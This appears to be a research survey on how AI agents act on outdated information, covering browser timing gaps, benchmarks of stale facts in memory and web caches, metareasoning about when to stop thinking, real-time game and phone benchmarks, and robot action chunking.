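In the ticket example, the agent could tell the browser to press "Buy" only if the price still reads 500 dollars. If the browser tests the price and presses the button in one indivisible step, this removes the last 0.13-second gap between the check and the click. A new advertisement elsewhere on the page no longer matters, because the precondition covers only the price. A precondition that also specifies which element receives the click might catch some of the invisible changes that Xu's comparison missed.

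A precondition's usefulness depends on its wording. A precondition that checks a digest of the price would block the purchase at 550 dollars, although the user was willing to pay 600. To avoid that, the browser would have to accept and evaluate the user's real condition, that the price is at most 600 dollars. Databases have long supported both kinds of test, on unchanged records and on stated conditions. The agent must also choose the right precondition, because one that omits the price does not protect against a price rise.

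Even a perfect browser check can detect only changes that have reached the browser. The shop can raise its price after the page last updated, or between the click and the charge, and only the shop's server can rule that out. Jiang and colleagues suggest the idea for future work and haven't built or tested it.

### Newer models and faster agents

Some of these tests used models that are now old, particularly GPT-4o. Better reasoning alone shouldn't change the result much, since the model usually has no information about the change when it chooses its action. Su and colleagues' results with two models from 2026 support this. On ordinary desktop tasks with no check, 17.4% of steps were stale with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 17.2% with Qwen3.8-27B. Nobody was interfering with the tasks, so these figures are the closest in these studies to a natural rate.

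However, Su and colleagues derive this rate from recorded changes on the screen, and halving it barely affected success on the desktop, so it is probably not a rate of harmful actions. NightWatch cancelled only about three actions per 100 desktop tasks, so most of the reduction must have come from elsewhere, chiefly from waiting for the screen to settle before taking the next screenshot. On a practice desktop, a misplaced click may only require another attempt. The same percentage would matter far more for an agent that buys things or deletes files.

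Chen and Wang used newer models to isolate the effect of the gap. Their test environment, ChronotopeGym, can pause the screen while the agent thinks or keep it running. In one task the agent has to click a slowly moving balloon, and in another it has to follow a trading signal that reverses after two seconds. Success was 100% when the screen was paused and 0% when it wasn't, even though the agent answered before the deadline. Success stayed at 100% when the agent saw the moving screen but answers that were correct for the first image still counted, which shows that the agent failed because its answers were out of date, not because the movement confused it.

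A small program could correct the click on the balloon by substituting the balloon's latest position just before sending the click. With Qwen3.8-27B, this raised success from 0 to 100 out of 100 trials without making the model any faster. Running the model again on a new screenshot was sometimes worse than sending the original click. When the balloon moved at two pixels per second, the original click always hit it, but the second run took so long that the new click always missed. A rerun worked well only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. For example, it succeeded in 98 of 100 trials when a login code was replaced.

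Repairs like this are safe when the new value doesn't affect the decision. A program can follow a button that has moved, or copy the new login code, without asking the model. If it updated the price the same way, it would buy the ticket for 700 dollars and exceed the user's limit. The reversed trading signal presents the same problem, because the agent now needs to sell instead of buy. Chen and Wang accept that such a change requires a new decision, and that their repairs are specific to each task.

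A faster agent leaves less time for the world to change before it acts. Chen and Wang also built a controller that keeps a compact history and avoids repeated calls to the model, which cut the median response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing agent. When both used the same 27-billion-parameter model with an eight-second deadline, the controller always succeeded and Agent S3 never did. With a one-second deadline, neither succeeded.

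Some of the delay comes from the software that connects the agent to the computer rather than from the model. In one such system measured in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agent speed, a click and the screenshot after it took 2.8 seconds on average, of which 2.1 seconds were fixed waits. Removing those waits would shorten the whole task, so the agent would use facts from earlier steps sooner. But it would barely shorten the gap between a screenshot and the click based on it, because the main wait comes before the screenshot. It could even make stale decisions more likely, because a screenshot taken too early may show a page that is still loading.

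## Whether models notice that their information is out of date

When a page changes between a screenshot and a click, the model has already chosen its action and can't react. But an agent often gets another turn between the change and the action. When the storage owner's approval arrives at 10:45, the harness can pass it to the model, and the model can list the jobs again before it deletes the file. It can do this without any information about the new job, as long as it recognises that the list from 10:00 may be out of date.

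### Deciding when to look again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models can judge when a tool result is likely to be out of date. They designed 76 scenarios, used GPT-4o to generate conversations from them, and kept the 1,864 that passed their quality checks. In each conversation, an assistant calls a tool and reports the result, and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer. The assistant should reuse the result if it is probably still true and otherwise call the tool again.

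Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The typical wait depends on how quickly the subject changes.

| Subject | Scenarios | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly, such as baggage rules | 29 | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes now and then, such as hotel rooms | 25 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
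| Changes quickly, such as share orders | 22 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

For each version, at least five people chose between answering directly and calling the tool, or said which way they leaned if they were unsure. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 samples on which people clearly agreed and dropped the other 46%, presumably the hardest ones. People preferred a direct answer in 1,904 of the remaining samples and a new call in 1,112.

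A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that guesses, always calls or never calls scores 50%. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation are then identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often with timestamps, even where people saw no need. They also called it more often in longer conversations, whether or not much time had passed.

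When the software stated the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few improved by 1 to 4%, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these scores. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases, so they seldom considered the time. A general reminder that time passes had little effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

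Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, each with at most eight billion parameters, to prefer the responses people preferred. After training on 50 scenarios, the models agreed with people far more often on the other 26, so the skill carried over to new subjects, although the same process had generated all the conversations.

Nothing in the outside world changes in this test, so the scores measure how closely models match people's judgment of when to check, not how often they act on false information. The scoring also treats a needless call and a missed call as equally bad. For the clean-up agent, a needless look at the job list takes about a second, while a missed one can make somebody lose a file.

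### When a later remark overturns an old fact

In other cases, the agent has already received the information that makes an old fact wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg, but never says they have stopped cycling. The two remarks are in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (pieces of words), most of it about other things.

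Each scenario comes with three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third mentions neither remark, but a good answer depends on the new one, as with a request for a commuting plan for this week. The table gives the share of good answers for each model.

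| Model | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | New fact must be applied | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
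| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Models can identify that a fact has changed and still fail to act on the change. When asked, Qwen3.5-27B usually answered that the old fact no longer held, but it applied the new one only about half as often. Every model did worst when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. Instructions to agents are often worded this way. For example, "delete the unused file" presupposes that nobody uses the file.

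The low scores in that column may exaggerate the problem, however. Someone with a broken leg may still want their bicycle maintained, and a user who says they ride every day seems to be giving newer information than the remark about the leg. Some of the changes are also debatable. In one example, a model is supposed to conclude that a user no longer lives in Portland because they found a desert scorpion in their boot, but the user could be on holiday. The requests for practical help are better evidence, and the best model still failed on more than a third of them.

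Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and retrieve the relevant ones for each question. All five used GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem, at 17.8%, scored higher than GPT-4o-mini did without a memory system, reading the history directly with some unrelated conversations cut to fit. On the practical requests, LightMem retrieved the new remark 68% of the time, but when it did, 79% of its answers were still wrong. The problem began at storage, when LightMem often found the old note that conflicted with the new remark but marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update. The rest stayed in memory with the same standing as the new remark.

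### Knowing the date but not using it

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that does not require inferring anything from a remark. In a typical case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and saves notes about fasting beforehand. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The notes have not changed, and nothing records whether the user attended. The assistant can call a clock.

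Four of the five models tested show their reasoning. When the appointment had passed and the prompt gave no date, these four checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations. Across several versions of the test, the reasoning for 342 of 346 answers included a statement that the appointment date had passed. In 116 of those 342 cases, the answer still treated the appointment as upcoming, for example by telling the user to prepare for it.

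DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 answers and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 53 of 88, but hy3 made it in only 5 of 87 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the date had passed.

Su, Wang and colleagues then had the software put the current date in the prompt, which reduced the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. A note that gave both dates and stated that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. Stating the conclusion helped more than supplying the date alone, even though the four models with visible reasoning could nearly always compare the dates correctly when asked directly.

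This may explain why stating the elapsed time had so little effect in Cheng and colleagues' test. A model told that "two minutes passed" still has to work out whether a share price or a baggage rule is likely to have changed. Telling the clean-up agent "the job list has changed since you read it" should work better than telling it "you read the job list 45 minutes ago".

As a side effect, more than half of the answers given after the note contained words associated with a completed appointment. Nobody had recorded whether the user went, and the passed date showed only that the plan was out of date. The count of answers overstates the problem because it comes from a word search that also picked up cautious phrasings.

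### Why old facts are hard to spot

Two consecutive messages look the same to a model whether they were sent two seconds or three months apart, unless the software adds the time. The model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its information is current, because a change it hasn't seen can't make it less confident.

In memory systems, an old fact also looks just as relevant as the new one. These systems usually search by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, so that texts with similar meanings score close to 1. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured these scores for 98 pairs of statements. Contradictions of the original statement scored 0.81 on average, and paraphrases scored 0.80. A contradiction can change less of the wording than a paraphrase does, as when "port 8000" becomes "port 8080". A search for the port number will therefore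 find both versions, and the scores don't indicate which one is current.

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has also been given the current information and a rule for choosing between the two. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, their accuracy fell to 44.6% and 87.8% respectively, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

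These figures probably overstate how much old memories influence the models. The updates in the test are invented, such as a claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the outdated answer is often the one the models learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the influence of old memories from that of training.

Nothing in the text links the broken leg to cycling, and a memory system may hold other notes that depend on the commute, such as a preferred route or a shopping list for bicycle gear. When one fact changes, the conclusions drawn from it stay in memory as separate notes.

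### Web pages that are old when they arrive

Checking a source again doesn't help if the tool returns an old copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the web-reading tools of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google between September and November 2026. They put pages containing unique codes on their own servers, asked each service about a page, changed the page and asked again. Their server logs showed whether the service had fetched the page a second time.

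OpenAI's service reused its stored copy of a page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three also answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another, so an agent can get an old copy the first time it requests a page. Websites can send instructions not to store a page or not to reuse it without checking, but all three services largely ignored them. In mid-October, Anthropic's began to follow the instruction not to store pages on the test site, though not consistently on public sites.

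Chen and colleagues also asked models for publicly available numbers that only increase, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain, so that the age of an answer was easy to measure. Answers from Google's models were almost always current. Those from OpenAI's models were typically about an hour behind, those from xAI's about eight hours and those from Anthropic's about eleven.

The answers didn't include the age of the copy. Anthropic's API returned the time it had fetched each page, so a harness could pass that time to the model or reject an old copy. The other three returned no such time in these tests. An agent that reads a price twice, ten minutes apart, may receive the same stored page both times and take the match as confirmation. Errors can persist too. After Chen and colleagues repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as they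 tested, up to about 11 hours.

### Timestamps and their limits

Timestamps are the simplest remedy, and models can learn to use them. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to make decisions such as whether to refresh stored data or ask a user to log in again. It chose correctly in 98.9% of cases when the prompt included the time, compared with 55.1% for a version without any time information. They still recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable.

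A model that has learned to trust timestamps will also trust wrong ones. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four sizes of Qwen3 a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note that put it in Room A. The three larger models ignored the note when it was plainly old. Across many variations of the test, giving the note a later date than the calendar entry raised the share of wrong choices by 26 percentage points for the smallest model and 56 points for the largest. The larger models read dates more accurately, so a false date misled them more. (Even the largest has only eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.)

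Web-reading tools could produce this kind of false date by accident. If a harness dates each tool result by when it arrived, an eleven-hour-old copy of a page that arrives now looks newer than a database record fetched ten minutes ago. The harness should instead date each result from when the source last confirmed it, as the web's caching rules do. If the tool doesn't supply that time, the harness should mark it as unknown.

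### Removing facts that newer ones replace

The surrounding software can also remove outdated facts before the model sees them. Yadav's system, MemStrata, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, along with the times when it became valid and stopped being valid. For example, the subject may be a service, the relation its port and the value 8000. When a new statement gives the port as 8080, the program records that the old value is no longer valid. Later searches return only facts that are still valid, so no model has to judge which one is newer.

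Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary retrieval on four sets of changing technical facts. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0% to 3% with MemStrata. But Yadav develops the system, the test used only one seven-billion-parameter model, and the facts followed simple templates. MemStrata also depends on detecting that two statements give different values for the same thing, so it would have no basis for connecting a broken leg with a commute.

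Other researchers' results on MemoryAgentBench, the source of Poikarayil and colleagues' questions, offer a partial check. *TEPA* (2026) describes a memory system whose score on one part of the benchmark rose from 63% to 89% when it withdrew outdated facts. A simple rule of always using the newest statement also scored 89%.

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested where such gains come from. GPT-4o-mini averaged 67.2% when it answered directly from the retrieved statements. It averaged 76.0% when it first listed the statements that matched the question and then picked the newest, and 78.0% when ordinary code picked the newest instead. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting the task into two steps rather than from taking the choice away from the model. These figures give little support to the title of an earlier version of the paper,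 *Don't ask the LLM to track freshness*. The two-step method showed no advantage on a test with dated chat histories, where it got 26 of 45 answers right, against 29 without it.

The benchmark also suits such rules unusually well, because its stated rule is that the newest fact is right. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that a fixed newest-wins program correctly answers 80.25% of its questions. For another 67 questions, the official answer depends on a statement that a newer one has replaced, so a program that correctly follows the rule is marked wrong. Outside the benchmark, the newest statement may be a mistake or a joke, or it may come from an old document that somebody uploaded late.

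Memory products that leave updates to a model depend on how good that model is. *StaleBench* (2026) tested three of them, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem. When Mem0 ran on the smaller of two models, its update step could relabel a memory without rewriting the outdated text, whereas the larger model did rewrite it.

### Tracking what depends on what

When an agent replaces a fact in its memory, the conclusions it drew from the old fact remain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this with a program that records which memories support which others. Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, recommends the hotel for that reason and bases a travel plan on the recommendation. When the hotel sells out, the program marks the availability as replaced, the recommendation as needing verification and the plan as a historical record. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance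 systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion so that a program could withdraw the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

PACMI keeps the old text because people also ask about the past. It answered every question about earlier facts correctly, while a rival method that rewrote old memories got 42% right.

PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes a fact that has since been replaced. Without that step, accuracy fell to 83%. When Wang and colleagues switched off the part that follows dependencies, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six earlier memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The test also supplied the dependency links, and finding them in ordinary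 text may be the harder problem.

Dependency links also flag too many memories. In one experiment in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), 2,047 memories depended on something that had changed, but only 608 were out of date. Deleting all the dependent memories would remove mostly good ones, so a changed dependency is better treated as a reason to check a memory than to delete it.

Chao and colleagues propose a remedy called CUPMEM. When a new remark arrives, a model decides which old notes to keep, replace or mark as uncertain. It also searches related areas of the user's life, such as commuting when the user mentions an injury. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini-3.1-pro. But on the practical requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM scored only 37.5%, while Gemini-3.1-pro scored 63.0% without a memory system. Cleaning up the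 memory helped the weaker model reject false assumptions, but the stronger model was still better at using the information it had.

### Better models or better software

The strongest evidence for relying on better models is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 58 errors in 87 answers, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none in 84. Cheng and colleagues' training results also support relying on better models, and handling a broken leg or a sold-out hotel takes common sense that a fixed rule lacks. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so its 65% ceiling probably doesn't hold for current ones.

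None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest result comes from *Words to World* (2026), which tests agents that control physical devices. Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models did so in 8. But those tasks test whether an agent can schedule and complete actions on time, which is a different skill from recognizing that a fact may be out of date.

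Better training can't give a model information it doesn't have, but the harness can log exactly when each fact arrived and compare a record's current version with the one the agent read. Software also helps weak models as much as strong ones. When Hu and Ramachandran resolved the conflict between the note and the calendar before the model saw it, all four sizes of Qwen3 chose almost perfectly.

The evidence therefore favours dividing the work between software and the model. Software should record when each fact was true, remove values that newer ones have clearly replaced, and tell the model in plain words what has changed. The model should then work out what the change means for the task, because rules fail at this. The software, not the model, should decide whether to check again before an action that can't be undone. When the storage owner's approval arrives at 10:45, the harness can fetch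 the current job list and give it to the model, which then has to recognise that the file is in use. This requires another tool call and another model step, and the job list can still change after the harness fetches it.

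## When thinking longer makes the answer late

Each extra second of reasoning usually improves an agent's choice for the situation it observed, but also makes the observation a second older. Beyond some point, the agent loses more from the delay than it gains from the better choice. In the 1980s, when computers were slow and robots often had to act before their programs had finished, researchers began to study where that point lies.

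### Programs that can stop at any moment

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot can't see an object until it emerges from behind a partition, and must classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The robot is more likely to classify an object correctly if it analyzes the image for longer, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it.

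If a robot has to decide what to do with each object arriving on a conveyor belt, a program that gives no answer until it has finished is useless when an object arrives before then. Dean and Boddy therefore propose anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. The answer improves as the program runs, typically fast at first and then more slowly. If several objects are on the belt, the robot should spend its next moment of computing on the one whose answer would improve most.

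Most of their analysis assumes that more thought never makes an answer worse. Towards the end they drop this assumption, because the world can change and make earlier observations obsolete. They consider a robot that takes its readings once, thinks, and then acts on a forecast based on those readings. Later readings give a better forecast but leave less time to think, so the robot must choose when to take its readings as well as how long to think.

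A software agent can often avoid part of this conflict by changing the order of its work. An agent that buys a plane ticket can work out which flights suit the user, and the most it should pay for each, before it looks up any prices. Once it reads the prices, it only has to make a quick comparison with those limits before buying.

### When to stop thinking

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written in 1990 and put online later, gives their method in two steps. The program keeps choosing the computation with the highest expected net benefit until no computation has a positive one. It then makes the move that looks best.

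A computation is useful only if it might change the choice. Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of α, and the program could study a rival move more closely. Let p(x) be the probability density of the rival's new estimated value x after that study. The expected benefit is

∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α.

Values below α add nothing, because the program would still make its original move. Likewise, an agent whose choice is already clear gains nothing by learning more about the alternatives.

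Russell tested a version of this method on the board game Othello against a standard program that searched six moves deep. His program won six of the eight games, but eight games are too few to show which program plays better. It also examined far fewer positions, about 76,000 compared with 4.6 million for its opponent.

An Othello board doesn't change while a program thinks, so delay only uses computing time. An agent in a changing environment also risks a premise becoming false while it thinks, so it should keep thinking only while the expected gain from a little more thought exceeds the expected loss from the delay.

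Let q(t) be the probability that the agent's choice after t seconds of thought is right for the state it observed. Suppose, as before, that changes that break a premise arrive at random at an average rate r. If a wrong choice and an invalidated one are both worth nothing, the chance of a good result is q(t) × exp(−r t). More thought raises this chance only while

q′(t) > r q(t).

The left side is how fast the choice is improving. The right side is how fast changes in the world are spoiling choices that would have been right.

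For example, suppose an agent has two options, so a guess is right half the time. Every ten seconds of thought halves its chance of error, and a premise fails once every 100 seconds on average.

| Thinking time | Right for the observed state | Premises still hold | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| 20 seconds | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| 40 seconds | 97% | 67% | 65% |
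| 60 seconds | 99% | 55% | 54% |

The agent does best if it stops thinking after about 20 seconds. After a minute, it almost always makes the right choice for the state it observed, but its overall result is barely better than that of an immediate guess.

An agent should think longer when the world changes more slowly, but not proportionally longer. If its premise fails every ten seconds on average, it should guess immediately. If the premise fails once an hour, it should think for about 70 seconds, and if once a day, for just under two minutes. When facts change slowly, the agent stops mainly because more thought no longer improves the answer much.

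A fixed wait after the decision doesn't change the best thinking time in this model. A wait of w seconds multiplies every figure in the last column by exp(−r w), so the same row is still best. The clean-up agent has good reason to check the job list again after its 45-minute wait for approval, but the wait doesn't justify thinking less beforehand.

The example treats all failures as equally bad, but deleting a file that somebody needs is worse than leaving an unused one in place. If acting on a failed premise carries a greater penalty, the agent should stop thinking sooner. Alternatively, a check just before the action can block it when the premise has failed and make the agent start again. However, if the premise fails at rate r and each attempt takes t seconds of thought, the agent needs exp(r t) attempts on average to pass the check. With a minute of thought and a premise that fails every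 ten seconds on average, it needs about 400 attempts.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can also stop too early. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, judge each computation as if it were the last one before the move, and show that this simplification doesn't hold in general. An agent may need to read eleven pages of a contract to learn whether a refund is due. If the answer is on the last page, none of the first ten seems worth reading by itself. Dean and Boddy's analysis also includes procedures that produce nothing useful until they finish, and the next experiment suggests that reasoning models are often like this.

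### Three games that do not wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue while the model thinks. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner that follows a fixed script. If the agent hasn't produced a move when the game advances, the snake and the Freeway player continue in the same direction, and the cook stands still.

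Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, so that their results wouldn't depend on the speed of a particular computer. They compared three kinds of agent:

- The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, and chooses a new move at every step.
- The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It may think through several steps of the game before it produces a list of moves.
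- The combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 reasons without interruption, while V3 chooses each move from the newest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far.

The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty. A score of 1 is the highest score reached. The times are approximate and assume the speed that Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

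| Tokens per game step | Time per step | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was the best of the three when the game was slow and the worst when it was fast. In one game of Snake, it saw that the nearest apple would lead the snake into a trap, but the snake kept moving while the agent was reasoning. The agent then followed a plan made for the old position and hit a wall. The reactive agent always acted on the current position but didn't look far ahead. When Wen and colleagues made the games harder at 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while the combined agent's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

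The researchers also tried cutting R1's reasoning short so that it would answer within each step. This agent averaged only 0.01, because R1 usually gave a usable move only if it finished reasoning in time. The combined agent avoids this problem by having a second model turn the unfinished reasoning into a move.

In another version, R1 wrote a short program that chose each move from the current state of the game, so the plan went out of date more slowly than a list of moves. At the fastest setting of Freeway, the program scored 0.35, compared with 0.12 for the list. But in Snake this approach never scored above 0.23, even when R1 had plenty of time, because R1 couldn't write a simple program that played well.

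The combined agent benefits from running two models at once. Even when the two had to share limited computing capacity, it scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, well above the reactive agent in Freeway and Overcooked. But the reactive agent sometimes did better. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.48 and the combined agent 0.42. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games at the same speed, the reactive agent scored slightly higher in Freeway and clearly higher in Overcooked. If a game moves fast enough, there is little useful reasoning to share before the next move is due.

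### A simulated phone with a running clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, applies time pressure to tasks closer to office work. It has 800 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The simulated clock runs while the model generates text, and new messages can arrive meanwhile. In one time-sensitive scenario, the agent has to ask some colleagues who will order a taxi, wait three minutes, and order one itself if nobody replies. A program checks each action that changes something against the correct actions and their permitted times.

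OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the conflict between thinking and punctuality clearly, because users can choose how much it reasons.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Carrying out instructions | Finding information | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 26.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at the first two kinds of task but worse at the third, time-sensitive tasks. No other model did well on these either. The best was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 8.5% with extended thinking and 8.1% without it. With extended thinking, Claude wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, so thinking longer doesn't have to slow down the whole task.

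Froger and colleagues then repeated the time-sensitive tasks without counting the time the model spent generating text. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude without extended thinking, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. About two thirds of GPT-5's attempts still failed, so speed was only part of the difficulty. Some scenarios also needed several actions at almost the same time, but the harness allowed only one tool call per step.

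These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Gaia2, predicted fast progress on the benchmark as a whole but expected time-based scenarios to need new methods as well as more training.

Two later benchmarks also keep the world moving while models think. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a cooperative bomb-defusal game whose clock can either run while a model writes or advance by a fixed amount per turn. Comparing the two settings separates poor reasoning from slow reasoning, as Gaia2's test without delay does. *ROAR* (2026) uses a multiplayer shooting game in which each agent runs independently, so being fast is an advantage. Ordinary test software removes that advantage by making the game wait until every agent has answered.

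### Training models to stop in time

The agents in the Gym and Gaia2 didn't learn from experience how long to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to decide this for itself. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in versions of Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing a road.

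Their training differs from the usual kind in three ways. The game keeps moving while the model reasons. The software inserts each new game state into the model's reasoning as it appears, instead of waiting for the model's next move. And training starts slowly, with 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually speeds up.

Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time. In Snake at 50 tokens per step, a model trained in a paused game scored 0.02 on familiar kinds of task. Training in a moving game raised this to 0.55, inserting new states raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. On a kind of task the model hadn't trained on, the final score was only 0.60, and nearly all the improvement came from the moving game.

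Inserting new states helped far more when the model had longer to think. At 200 tokens per step, it raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. A harness for office agents could similarly tell the model, while it is reasoning, that a record has changed, although a model without this training might not use the message well.

The training also changed how the agents failed. The table shows results for a Frogger task the agents were not trained on. The second method limits the model to a fixed number of tokens before each move.

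| Training method | Tokens per step | Success | Hit while not acting | Failed through a bad move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit | 400 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Real-time training | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Paused game | 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit | 50 | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Real-time training | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

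With plenty of time, the fixed limit worked slightly better than real-time training. At the fastest speed, the model with the fixed limit acted on time but badly, while the model trained in a paused game was always still thinking when a car hit it. The model trained in real time learned to think longer about some moves than others, much as it would under the stopping rule. It learned when to stop from the rewards alone, without being given the formula or the rate of change.

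The two kinds of failure don't show how often decisions were stale, because a move based on an old position would presumably count as a bad move, just like one that was wrong from the start. The results also come from one small model in two simple games. Schneider and colleagues point out that nobody can slow down the physical world early in training.

### How robots act while they compute

Many recent robots use a model that turns camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot needs its next chunk before the current one runs out. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives a computing time of 150 milliseconds for one such model, π0.5. If the robot starts a new movement every 50 milliseconds, the camera images are three movements old by the time the new chunk is ready.

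The simplest solution is for the robot to hold still while it computes. Its position then matches the camera image, but the work takes longer and other things can still move. Alternatively, the robot can continue with the old chunk and switch to the new one when it arrives. It should skip the first three movements of the new chunk, because their time has passed.

The switch can still cause a jerk. If the old chunk was taking the arm round the left of a cup and the new one takes it round the right, the arm may suddenly change direction halfway. Real-time chunking (RTC) reduces this problem by holding fixed the movements the robot will make while it computes the new chunk, then fitting the new chunk to them.

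However, RTC needs extra computation. In *Same Path, Less Time*, it made π0.5 take 1.79 times as long, which raised the delay from three steps to six. The robot's movements join more smoothly, but the new ones are based on an older image. π0.5 builds each chunk in several rounds of refinement. Using only one round would reduce the delay to two steps but would presumably lower the quality.

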